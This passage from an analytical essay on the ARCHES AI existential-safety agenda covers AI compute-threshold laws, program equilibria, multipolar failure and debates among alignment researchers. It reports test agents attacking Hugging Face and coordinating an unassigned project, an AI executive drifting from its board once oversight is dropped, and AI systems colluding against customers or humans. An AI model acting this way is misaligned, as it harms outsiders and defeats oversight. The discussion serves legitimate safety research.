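Three American states set the limit ten times higher and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. The figures are the same in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the final bill; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

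| Law | Operations used in training | Developer's annual revenue | Who can change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10²⁵ | no test | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ | more than $500 million | lawmakers, with yearly official advice |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10²⁶ | more than $500 million | lawmakers, with yearly official advice |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10²⁶ | more than $500 million | lawmakers, with yearly official advice |

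Large developers in these states must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Under these laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Harm on this scale is far less than extinction, but Critch and Krueger expected many people to want oversight of systems well short of prepotence.

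The Illinois law comes closest to what they proposed. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The public gets a redacted report. These rules are a practical answer to the beekeeper's problem of examining someone else's system without exposing the owner's secrets.

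The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's requirements, including the developer's own published plan, so a developer could pass with a plan that overlooked the main danger. California's lawmakers dropped a similar audit requirement from their bill before passing it.

California's law, which the other two closely follow, also sets no particular safety standard, so it doesn't identify anything that developers must never build. Some bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but in late November 2026 Tam reported in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none had become law.

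The European Commission explains its limit as a way to capture the most advanced models of the time, and the legal figures are not estimates of how much computing power it would take to build a prepotent system. A limit meant to capture the most advanced models should rise as developers use more computing power. But a single number can't serve that purpose for long and also catch a particular dangerous ability, because the limit for that should fall as developers find more efficient methods.

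The limits in the laws are also based on the training of one model, while Direction 26 is about the capacity of a group. A company that owns enough computers to train a very large model isn't covered by the state laws until it starts training one. The training limits don't include the number of copies the company runs afterwards, although prepotence depends on what all the copies do together.

An American export rule of November 2026 does limit capacity, though its purpose is to restrict China and other rival countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies from those countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

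If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ a second, or nearly 10²⁵ a year. By this rough calculation, a company just below the capacity limit could reach the EU's training limit in about a year and the American states' limit in about ten years.

### Settling just below the limit

Critch and Krueger warn that a published limit on computing power could work like a speed limit, which leads most people to drive at or near it. Developers might acquire slightly less computing power than the amount that requires an audit. Regulators should therefore set the limit low enough that they would be comfortable with many groups just below it.

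Whether developers do this probably depends on how burdensome it is to cross the limit. A company with billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to train a worse model to avoid publishing a safety plan, and few companies would turn away customers to keep revenue below $500 million. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations so far, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts are roughly right, many developers will exceed the limit. The warning is more plausible for a limit that triggers a ban or a slow licensing process.

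There has been little time to find out, because California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in January 2028.

Lawmakers have closed some of the easiest loopholes. New York and Illinois count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning along with the original training. Otherwise, a developer could train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and add another 0.5 × 10²⁶ afterwards without crossing the limit. The state laws also combine the revenues of affiliated companies, and the export rule combines the computing power of linked data centres.

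Falling compute needs are a more serious problem, because the compute required for a dangerous ability can drop below a limit without anyone trying to evade it. Suppose an ability takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today and that number halves every year. In one year it will be 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is below the American limit, and in four years it will be 10²⁵, which no longer exceeds the EU's limit. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, reinforcement learning and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) as threats to the EU's threshold.

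The EU is better prepared for this than the American states. The Commission can amend the limit to reflect better algorithms or hardware. It can also designate a model below the limit if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. An earlier version of California's bill let the state's Attorney General adjust who was covered, but lawmakers replaced this with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. If compute needs halved every year and lawmakers took two years to act on the advice, the limit would be four times too high by the time they changed it.

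Another approach is to base the threshold on what AI systems can do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose defining the point at which automated AI research would be likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed it would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. This threshold is closer to the purpose of Direction 26 because it is tied to a danger, but it is much harder to measure, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's progress illustrates. Regulators could combine the two approaches, using a limit on computing power to decide which developers to examine and tests of ability to decide what those developers have to do.

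Fist and colleagues also recommend work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement about AI. Critch and Krueger's idea of a treaty on relative prepotence would depend on technology like this.

ARCHES did not suggest a figure for a limit in 2020. Governments have since chosen figures, but without the theory of dominance that was supposed to justify them.

### Social contract learning

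Direction 27 is research on AI systems that learn and respect the unwritten terms on which people live together. In one example, a woman offers a man she is dating a chance to sell his company's goods to her employer at an exorbitant price. Although his company would profit and he has never read the relevant law, he may refuse because she would be acting in bad faith towards her employer. Critch and Krueger want AI systems to show similar restraint towards people and institutions other than the ones they serve.

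ARCHES recommends studying self-driving cars. When two such cars meet, the cars and their passengers make at least four agents. Each car has to respect the other while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep that person as a customer. With thousands of cars, manufacturers also have to prevent traffic jams that no single car would cause. A car therefore has to serve many people besides its passenger, on terms that all of them will tolerate.

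Some of these terms are easier to learn by watching than by reading the law. For example, a driver may edge forward at a junction to show that he means to go first, and other drivers understand this. But a self-driving car that learns by imitation may also learn to break the speed limit. It would need to distinguish customs that keep people safe from those that are merely common.

Success would also be hard to measure. A very timid car might have an excellent accident record because it makes everyone else wait. Critch and Krueger chose a good setting for studying the problem, but they did not specify a test for when a system had learned the social contract.

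ARCHES argues that this is relevant to extinction because a catastrophe would be an extreme disruption of social order, so systems that avoid smaller disruptions might also avoid the largest one. The argument is reasonable for sudden disasters such as wars but weaker for slow ones, since companies could pollute the air for decades without breaking any law or custom. Learning today's norms, even perfectly, would not teach a system about harms that people have not yet noticed.

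The Hugging Face incident showed that norms AI agents follow among themselves may do little to protect outsiders. Training cars to cooperate with each other could likewise make traffic smooth but dangerous for cyclists.

Critch and Krueger also worry that, even if the methods worked well on the road, someone might apply them too early in an area where they were inadequate.

### Reimplementation security

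An AI system's safeguards for other people are of little use if its owner can remove them. Direction 28 is research on preventing individual stakeholders from modifying or rebuilding a system in ways that endanger everyone else. Critch and Krueger compare such a system to an employee who can make large payments from his company's bank account. One hopes an outsider couldn't get him to misuse that power just by slipping him a drug.

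ARCHES suggests obscuring a program's code before releasing it to the public, and putting more effort into this for more dangerous systems. Inside a company, developers could test and change parts of a powerful system without being able to read all of it. Governments could also monitor and restrict hardware that would let someone reverse-engineer such a system.

The main drawback is that this limits open release. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets others study the model, fix its faults and adapt it to their needs. The same access lets someone remove its safeguards, so a developer can't have all the benefits of open release while preventing every dangerous modification.

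Security can also make a system harder to correct later, even if no AI system turns that security against people. An honest developer might find a fault in a system it had made very hard to alter. The developer would need to keep some way of making repairs, which an attacker might try to steal.

The American state laws cover only part of this. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. This might prevent theft, but it does not apply to models that developers have chosen to publish, which are the easiest to modify.

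Companies may not be protecting even their unreleased weights adequately. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. If he is right, better security against theft is more urgent than hiding how a public program works.

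This direction was fairly concrete in 2020 because program obfuscation and intrusion detection were already established fields. But Critch and Krueger recognised that researchers would first have to find forms of obfuscation that worked well with machine learning without slowing it down significantly.

### Human-compatible equilibria

Even secure and well-behaved AI systems could gradually leave people with nothing to do. Direction 29 is research on stable outcomes that do not destroy or replace the humans involved.

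Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem with a story about Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. She learns that her competitors pay specialist firms to make their pages rank higher in Google's search results, so she hires one to design her layout. She still falls behind, so she lets the firm choose her headlines too. Eventually the firm writes whole posts for her by imitating those of more successful companies, and Alice no longer contributes to her own blog.

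Alice made every decision herself, and each was sensible given what her competitors were doing. She may not mind the result, since she now has more time for her clients. The story is about losing a role rather than a life, so it bears on extinction only if people lose so many roles that they can no longer influence what happens to them, as in the machine economy.

Critch and Krueger give three reasons why someone might replace a human with a program. The human may be too slow or make worse decisions. The human also can't show others what is in her mind, whereas a program's owner can let others inspect the program. People may therefore trust the program more, even when the human is equally trustworthy.

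They analyse this using program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs then interact. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace her own program after seeing the other's.

For example, suppose two traders each get 3 points if both are honest and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single ordinary round, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. But if each submits a program that is honest when the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise, both get 3 points. A trader who replaced her program with one that always cheats would get only 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

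A human could never pass this test, because she isn't identical to any program. Critch and Krueger therefore look at programs that are honest whenever they can prove that the other side will be honest too. If each program simulated the other, it would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. In 2019, Critch showed that programs can avoid this by searching for proofs. If there were a proof that both programs would be honest, each would find it and be honest. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, then implies that such a proof exists.

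A human-compatible equilibrium extends this to people. Informally, it consists of a human H, a program P that models her and an AI system Q, and it has to meet two conditions:

- P and Q are in program equilibrium.
- The way P plays against Q is an excellent prediction of how H would play against Q.

Q can then reason about P as a stand-in for the human. Critch and Krueger suggest building a simple case, with P taken from cognitive science. They hope this could keep people from being shut out of a machine economy merely because nobody can prove they are trustworthy.

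This is the most precise of the four proposals and the furthest from practical use. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the human. Experiments on cooperation among AI agents can't provide a good model of the human, since the agents don't have to predict a person. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the research might even make matters worse by helping AI systems cooperate stably with one another but poorly with humans.

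The definition also leaves out whether the human's role is worth having. Critch and Krueger mention a trivial game in which the other player asks "Are you human?" and pays anyone who is. Nobody would replace the human in that game, but the role lasts only as long as someone is willing to pay.

### A toy calculation of market share

What happened to Alice's blog can also happen to a whole population of firms. In an invented example, fully automated firms start with 1% of a market and grow by 50% a year, while all other firms grow by 5%. The ratio of automated to other business then grows by a factor of 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43, each year.

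| Year | Automated firms' share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 68% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 26 | 99% |

Automated firms reach 99% in about 26 years, although no one chose that result. Customers may simply have bought whatever was cheaper. For the first five years, the change might not look important enough to justify a new law.

The result depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the automated firms grew by 10% a year instead of 50%, they would take almost 200 years to reach a 99% share. A tax or a safety rule that reduced their advantage could therefore delay this considerably. If a government removed the advantage after ten years, the automated firms' share would stay at 26%.

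The share could also settle without government action. Suppose many customers insist on dealing with people, so the automated firms' advantage shrinks as they expand and disappears once they have 60% of the market. Firms that employ humans would keep the other 40%. This would be a human-compatible equilibrium in the broad sense, and it would last as long as customers had that preference and could afford to act on it.

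A falling share does not by itself mean that people become poorer. In the original example, the other firms grow to about 3.6 times their original size over 26 years. But the whole market would then be more than 380 times its original size, which is hard to believe. If the market grew by only 5% a year and the shares changed in the same way, the automated firms would have to take customers from the other firms, and the other firms would shrink to about 3% of their original size.

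## Whether aligned AI systems would solve coordination by themselves

Owners whose firms were losing customers to automated rivals could use AI systems of their own. A system that worked entirely for its owner could follow the market more closely than any person and negotiate with rivals' systems around the clock. If it were good enough, it could warn its owner that competition was leading everyone towards disaster and help arrange a way out. Single/single alignment would then take priority, and much of the work that Critch and Krueger want on many stakeholders and many systems might be unnecessary.

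### The case for starting with one system

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety". Paul Christiano, who led early work on training AI from human preferences, disagreed in the comments. He argued that AI systems much more competent than people might try to do things nobody wants, and that developers can prevent this if they can control what their systems try to do.

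Christiano also described how a method for aligning AI with one person could extend to groups. Firms and governments, which people already know how to form, could use the same method, and AI systems that each represent one person could deal with one another in markets or democracies. Critch had written that using alignment methods to govern powerful AI built specifically to make the world safer was essentially an attempt to take over the world. Christiano called this a leap, since aligned AI might simply help people negotiate and draft agreements.

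Another commenter, posting as Nisan, suggested that an agent that reliably does what one person wants could lead to an agent that helps two people write a contract within limits set by a third. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of a rule that AI must almost never deceive people into thinking it is human. To comply, a developer has to train a system to follow the rule and make sure it still does so in unfamiliar situations. Both tasks involve a single system, even if the rule protects everyone.

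In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch had already answered the most ambitious version of this idea, in which someone builds a superintelligent machine, aligns it with themselves and asks it how to organise society. He called this "mathematically valid" but didn't expect it to happen. As powerful institutions came closer to having such a machine, they would compete over whose values it served, so people would have to solve the problems of delegation along the way.

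This is a good answer to a plan that relies on one final machine. It is less effective against Christiano's proposal, because ordinary AI advisers could help during those years of tension. The advisers would have to become good at arranging agreements before other systems became powerful enough to make the agreements urgent.

Critch also answered that giving everyone a faithful system wouldn't automatically make society healthier. He compared it to "turning up the volume" on each person's ability to act. The world might become so complicated that people could no longer follow important developments or hold the economy to account. Christiano replied that AI could help people understand and influence such a world, which would again be a single/single problem. But Critch wants systems that fit into society as well as serve their users. This means outsiders can see how the systems work and that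 they are beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expects disputes over what the systems are doing to increase political instability and competition.

### What companies have reason to pay for

Critch thinks companies will do most of the work on single/single alignment, even if that work is necessary. A company loses customers to a rival if its product ignores their wishes. He told the Future of Life Institute that there was no chance of Uber, Google or Amazon neglecting robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change, such as when a car trained on dry roads has to drive in rain. He also counted Netflix's challenge to predict what its users would like as an alignment problem.

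He expected work on some other problems to become profitable later. In 2020, he had not seen technology companies advertising for engineers to make AI systems easier to understand, but he thought such engineers would be in high demand within ten years. Demand for work on fairness and accountability might grow in a similar way.

That leaves harms that no customer will pay to prevent. Driving gets Alice to work on time, but the damage from her exhaust is spread over everyone, and her own share is too small to make her stop. Critch thinks human extinction is most likely to come from externalities like this between AI systems with different designers and owners.

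Critch compared the lack of responsibility to a medical bill. A patient sees a specialist, but nobody has obtained the insurer's authorisation. The patient, the doctor or the administrator could have checked, and none of them wanted the patient to go without care. Critch expects humanity to die of a failure like this, in which everyone knows the outcome is bad but preventing it is nobody's job in particular.

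Critics have challenged both parts of the argument. Krueger, Critch's co-author, does not think economic incentives will solve single/single delegation well enough or soon enough. Nisan similarly told Critch that a product may not be aligned enough to be safe for the world just because it passes a company's internal review and doesn't immediately provoke lawsuits. Customers can reward only what they notice. They will notice a bad film recommendation, but not that a system behaves well only in the situations its developer thought to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

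The second part, that nobody has reason to prevent widely spread harms, is too strong as a general claim. Governments employ regulators to prevent such harms, and Shah considered Critch's view less persuasive because regulation and national security agencies would already be working against anything that could plausibly cause extinction. The argument is stronger between countries, as Critch's example of self-driving cars shows. A country can require Uber's and Waymo's cars to coordinate with each other before it allows them on its roads, but no central regulator could impose such a rule on every country.

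### Ten firms and one agreement

A simple game can show what faithful AI systems can and can't do for their owners. In it, ten firms each have a perfectly obedient AI system. A firm earns 5 by deploying its system, but each deployment reduces every firm's earnings by 1, including the deploying firm's.

| Firms that deploy | Each firm that deploys gets | Each firm that holds back gets | Total for all ten |
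|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | −5 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | −20 |
| 9 | −4 | −9 | −45 |
| 10 | −5 | – | −50 |

If *k* other firms deploy, a firm gets 4 − *k* by deploying and −*k* by holding back. Deploying is better by 4, whatever the others do. But if all ten firms deploy, each gets −5, whereas each would get 0 if none did. None of the AI systems has disobeyed or made a mistake, since an adviser asked only whether its firm should deploy would correctly answer yes.

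A better adviser would suggest an agreement under which all ten firms hold back and any firm that breaks its promise pays a penalty. If the agreement works, every firm gets 0. Christiano's side expects aligned AI to help with agreements like this, and it could help a great deal by working out the payoffs, drafting the terms and finding a version that every firm will sign.

The agreement would still need verification. If inspectors catch a secret deployment with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, a firm that cheats gains 4 − *pF* on average. To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than 8 if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than 40 if it is 10%. A firm may be unable to pay the larger penalty. AI could make inspections cheaper and more thorough, but an obedient system would also help its owner hide a deployment.

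Someone also has to collect the penalty. Courts can do this within a country, but if the ten firms were ten governments, the others might have to rely on sanctions, which are expensive for the countries that impose them.

It is also hard to get every firm to join. If nine firms hold back, the tenth gets 4 by staying out and only 0 by signing. The agreement could take effect only if all ten sign, so that a firm that refused would get −5 when everyone deployed. But the other nine might go ahead without it, because they would then get −1 each instead of −5. Even if only six firms hold back, they get −4 each, which is slightly better than if everyone deploys. The four outsiders then get 1 each, so every firm would prefer to be one of them. Better negotiators don't necessarily solve this, since each would try to keep its own firm outside.

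So far, the ten firms have borne all the harm, which totals 10 per deployment. Suppose instead that only 1 falls on the firms, at 0.1 each, and the other 9 falls on the public. If all ten deploy, each firm gets 4 and the public loses 90. The total is still −50, but the firms no longer want an agreement to hold back, because it would reduce each firm's payoff from 4 to 0. The public would therefore suffer the loss even if the firms' AI systems could bargain perfectly.

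The public therefore needs some power over the decision, such as a right to sue or a tax. A tax of 9 on each deployment, equal to the harm to the public, would make deploying unprofitable. Giving the public its own AI advisers would not be enough unless the firms had to take notice of them.

Outside influence can also go wrong. In the same discussion, Daniel Filan warned Critch that established companies often capture their regulators, which then treat them leniently and hinder new competitors. But he thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably reduce extinction risk in particular. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, and outsiders may be less biased than a company's own staff about how dangerous its technology is.

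### Would the owners let it happen?

Extinction differs from the second version of the game because the owners would die too. An adviser that served them well should therefore try to prevent it. Critch's stories about the production web, which he wrote partly to answer his critics, did not convince Christiano on this point. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell its board that the company was heading for a catastrophe.

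Critch replied that the board would already have told it not to. At first, the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, and rivals that hold fewer of them move ahead. The board then tells the AI to carry on without the meetings. The AI may warn the members that its decisions will gradually move away from what they want, but they accept this to keep up with rivals. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to reach a deal, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

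Critch considered such an AI highly, though imperfectly, aligned. Christiano considered it misaligned, because it kept the board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the members really wanted, and he thought preventing this was a central purpose of alignment research. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "aligned", but it also depends on how much supervision an AI needs to stay faithful. If it needs very little, the board gains almost nothing by giving up the checks, and single/single research could prevent the outcome in the story. If it needs many hours of human attention, competition will create pressure to cut those hours even when the technology is good.

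They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the second owner's share of the economy will have shrunk by only about 31% by the time the economy is 10,000 times larger. Christiano argued on similar grounds that competition alone would take an extremely long time to displace human values. Critch accepted that supporting humans would be cheap in the long run. He worried about the early years of rapid change, when companies or cultures that ignored human interests might gain small advantages too gradually to alarm regulators.

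In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch called improving agents and improving institutions both valuable and "arguably necessary". The first means making sure that each agent strongly prefers to keep humans alive and in control. The second means reducing competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

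Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, thought the first would be mostly enough. He argued that a bargain is feasible because a few countries and companies control most of the world's AI industry. Honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of these countries and companies that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman expected the leaders to treat this danger like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, rather than like climate change. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single system.

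The better comparison depends on how the disaster develops. A leader who learns that an AI system will kill everyone next month has an overwhelming personal reason to stop it. If the warning is instead that industry will make the air unbreathable in eighty years, the leader is in much the same position as leaders reading climate reports today. The machine economy in ARCHES is closer to this second case, at least until its final stages, and accurate warnings have not been enough to stop climate change.

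### Agents that can read each other's code

AI systems might be able to make promises that people can't. In a program equilibrium of the kind Tennenholtz described, each of the ten firms could submit a program that holds back if the other nine programs are identical to it and deploys otherwise. All ten would hold back, and each firm would get 0. If one firm submitted a different program, the other nine would deploy, and that firm would get at most −5. The firms wouldn't need a court, because the programs would carry out the penalty.

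This works only if the firms can check that the program they read is the one that will run. A firm could publish one program and secretly run another, so inspection is still needed. Requiring identical programs is also fragile, since one harmless difference between two programs would make all ten firms deploy. Critch's 2019 result on programs that look for proofs about each other removes the need for identical copies. But someone would have to prove how a rival's system will behave, which is far harder for a large trained network than for a few lines of code.

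Even with perfect verification, a program equilibrium can be unfair, because the ability to make binding commitments can help one firm exploit the others. Suppose one firm submits a program that always deploys, and the other nine submit programs that hold back if every other program is the expected one and deploy otherwise. The first firm gets 4 and the others get −1 each. None of the nine can do better by changing its program, because the rest would then deploy and leave it with −5 or worse.

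The same method can support a cartel. Ten shops might each earn 1 when they compete on price and 3 when they all charge high prices, while a shop that undercuts all the others earns 8. If each shop uses a program that charges a high price only when the other nine use the same program, all ten earn 3. A shop that changed its program to undercut the rest would trigger low prices everywhere and earn 1. The shops' AI systems would serve their owners well at the customers' expense.

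Critch valued research on getting separately trained agents to cooperate because it could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of AI systems. But he also warned that the same research could help AI systems collude and exclude people, who might gradually lose influence and even be replaced.

Automatic commitments could also start a war. In one scenario from the 2021 discussion, rival governments let AI systems make military decisions, and the systems commit to immediate retaliation, sincerely advising leaders that this is the safest strategy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the fighting spreads too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would give irreversible control of weapons to systems so bad at predicting the risk. The reply was that leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well in other fields. The scenario requires poor judgement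 by both people and machines, but not disloyalty by either.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, wrote in a reply to Christiano under Critch's 2020 post that any sufficiently capable AI might turn out to be good at coordinating without special effort, but that this was not guaranteed. She added that if the systems were not aligned with their users, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating. Disobedient systems are easier to stop if they can't work together. This is a good reason to make progress on single/single alignment before giving AI agents powerful new ways to make agreements with one another.

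In the Hugging Face incident, the agents organised a joint project that nobody had assigned, which makes it more plausible that capable agents can coordinate without a special theory of cooperation. The incident also supports Critch's fear that agents may cooperate well with one another and badly with everyone else. But it can't show whether the argument for aligned advisers is right, because that argument applies only to systems that do what their owners want, and OpenAI did not want these agents to attack anyone.

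Researchers could test the argument more directly by having AI agents play the ten-firm game, each instructed to serve one firm. They could first let the agents talk, then add inspections and penalties, and finally shift most of the harm to a public that has no agent. Christiano's position would gain support if agents in the first version kept agreements without being told to seek them. The last version would show whether an agent that serves its owner well ever increases the harm to other people. A laboratory game would still leave out much of what makes real agreements difficult, since powerful systems could hide resources or change the rules.

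### Where the next researcher should go

Kosoy proposed comparing progress in three areas: what AI systems can do, how well one system can serve one user, and how well all the systems together serve society. If the ability to serve a single user falls behind what AI systems can do, the future may contain almost nothing that people value. If only the ability to serve society falls behind, a small group might control the AI and abuse its power, or factions might go to war. Which problem deserves more work depends on how fast each would progress anyway, how hard each is, and whether work on serving society must wait for better single systems.

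Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether better alignment research makes the systems that companies release safer. Critch's view was roughly that it only leads companies to release them sooner. For example, if a company will release an assistant once it gets 99% of its tasks right, an advance in research might let the company release it in March instead of September, but the assistant would be no more reliable. Christiano thought that companies would weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so the same advance might lead a company to release a more reliable but slower assistant.

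Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's production web accept less faithful systems because those systems are faster, which fits the second model better than the first. Critch answered that companies would require each system to be reliable enough to benefit its owner, and that this could be far too little reliability to keep humanity safe.

If people mainly need better institutions, it is also unclear that computer scientists should build them. Christiano thought that improving institutions before AI transforms them was among the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that the work would look much like AI research. Shah similarly noted that humanity had usually dealt with such problems through regulation, without much technical research. The ten-firm game partly supports them, since a tax is a political solution, but inspectors need technical methods to find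 out what each firm has deployed.

Shah gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from systems that don't try to do what their users want, if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. He was inclined to think the dangers from interactions among many people and systems were similarly important. He thought progress was easier on the single-system problem because it is better defined, and he later leaned towards technical researchers working on that problem. But he thought a person's interest in the subject mattered more than this difference.

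Critch also put researchers' interest in a topic first. He told the Future of Life Institute that someone indifferent between robustness and transparency should choose transparency, and someone indifferent between transparency and delegation involving several stakeholders should choose delegation, as long as they were making headway and it would not ruin their career. He did not want Christiano or other established alignment researchers to abandon their work.

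Shah estimated in 2020 that people motivated by long-term risks were putting ten to a hundred times as much effort into intent alignment as into governance and problems with many stakeholders and systems. Given that gap, someone could agree with him that single-system research was easier to make progress on and still think that the next researcher would do more good in the neglected areas.

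## How far the report changed what researchers study

After 2020, researchers did more work on failures involving many people and many AI systems, and some of it cites ARCHES or shares an author with it. But several people were already studying the subject before May 2020, and companies later deployed so many AI agents that researchers had another reason to study groups of them. Only changes that neither the earlier work nor these deployments explain can be credited to ARCHES.

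### Work that came first

Four texts from 2019 had already discussed scenarios other than a single misaligned agent. In one, a report published in January, K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that advanced AI would probably consist of many services, each doing a limited task, rather than one general agent with goals of its own. In another, the March post "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano described society gradually losing its influence to many automated systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure.

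David Manheim's paper on multiparty failures followed in April. It describes ways AI systems can fail because of one another, for example when one feeds another misleading information. Manheim illustrates the difficulty with poker, where a player who bets low on a strong hand to draw others in has to predict how they will respond. Predicting this gets harder with every extra player and round of betting. In December, Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk released a research agenda on how powerful AI systems could avoid catastrophic conflict with one another.

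ARCHES lists none of these four texts in its bibliography, though it does list earlier work by both Manheim and Christiano. Timing may explain the omission, since Critch and Krueger had been writing for some months when Drexler's report came out. A bibliography also shows little of what people have heard in conversation, and Critch thanks Christiano, among others, for talks that each lasted at least three hours.

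Clifton's agenda casts some doubt on a claim in the preface to ARCHES, where Critch and Krueger write that they know of no technical research agenda that explicitly discusses existential risk from AI at length. Clifton's agenda was technical, dealt with catastrophes, and had been public for five months when ARCHES appeared. However, its publisher is mainly concerned with suffering on a vast scale, so the claim may still hold if "existential risk" means extinction.

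Some of the report's scenarios also had predecessors, several of which Critch lists in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a race in which developers neglect safety, and ARCHES cites their paper. In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually stops serving human values. The machine economy in ARCHES is very similar, though the report's bibliography doesn't include him. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had proposed the term "structural risk" for dangers that come from the relationships between parties, such as deep distrust between two armed countries.

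Dafoe was also working on a much larger project, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) date its first draft to August 2019, nine months before ARCHES appeared. Dafoe also gave Critch and Krueger editorial feedback, so either project could have influenced the other.

### How Critch changed the count

ARCHES reached many of its first readers in a shortened form. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah summarised the introduction and categories of Critch and Krueger's report but not its research directions. According to a comment on the report's LessWrong page, he left them out because they would have made the summary too long and he thought the rest was more important on average. The twenty-nine directions fill more than half of the report's main text, so people who relied on the summary learned a way of classifying problems but little about how to work on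 them.

In his November 2020 essay, Critch turned the report's count of humans and AI systems into a way of describing how socially complicated a field of research is. He says he formed his views mostly while writing ARCHES, but the essay adds two categories, zero/single and zero/multi, for research that involves no human stakeholder. These categories involve no delegation in the report's sense, because there is nobody to hand over a task.

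It had also become an argument about priorities, which ARCHES had avoided. Critch writes that his order, from least to most socially complex, roughly matches the importance and neglect of the problems each field addresses. His scores for helpfulness to existential safety bear this out:

| Human stakeholders | Research areas he scored | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | robustness, agent foundations, multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 |
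| One | preference learning, side effects, human–robot interaction, interpretability | 4.75 |
| Several | fairness, computational social choice, accountability | 7 |

Critch chose both the categories and the scores, so the pattern isn't independent evidence that problems with several stakeholders matter more. The number of AI systems seems to matter much less to him than the number of humans. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by interacting, a score of only 2. He thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast machines that might endanger people.

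None of the ten areas falls under single/multi, although ARCHES had proposed eight research directions for that category. This is partly because Critch scored fields that already had researchers and placed each under the simplest arrangement it applied to.

Even people who disagreed with Critch found it useful to classify problems by the number of humans and AI systems involved. In the comments on his essay, Christiano argued that society had obvious ways to get from "single/single alignment" to "multi/multi alignment", keeping the report's numbers but returning to the word "alignment" in place of "delegation". In the same discussion, Critch adopted the term "structural risk" as a helpful name for the dangers he had in mind, and said it should also apply to the internal structure of an AI system.

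### The cooperative AI programme

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is the clearest case of researchers outside Critch's own projects citing ARCHES. Dafoe worked on AI governance at Oxford, and his seven co-authors were at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A footnote describes ARCHES as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that "in part emphasizes problems of cooperation". The footnote also cites two other recent statements with similar aims, one of them the authors' own workshop announcement. It acknowledges ARCHES as related work but gives no sign that ARCHES shaped the paper.

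Dafoe and colleagues define their subject as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They organise it around four abilities: understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. They treat each party's goals as given, which leaves most of alignment outside the field. Their examples are self-driving cars and preparing for pandemics, and, unlike ARCHES, they do not organise their work around extinction.

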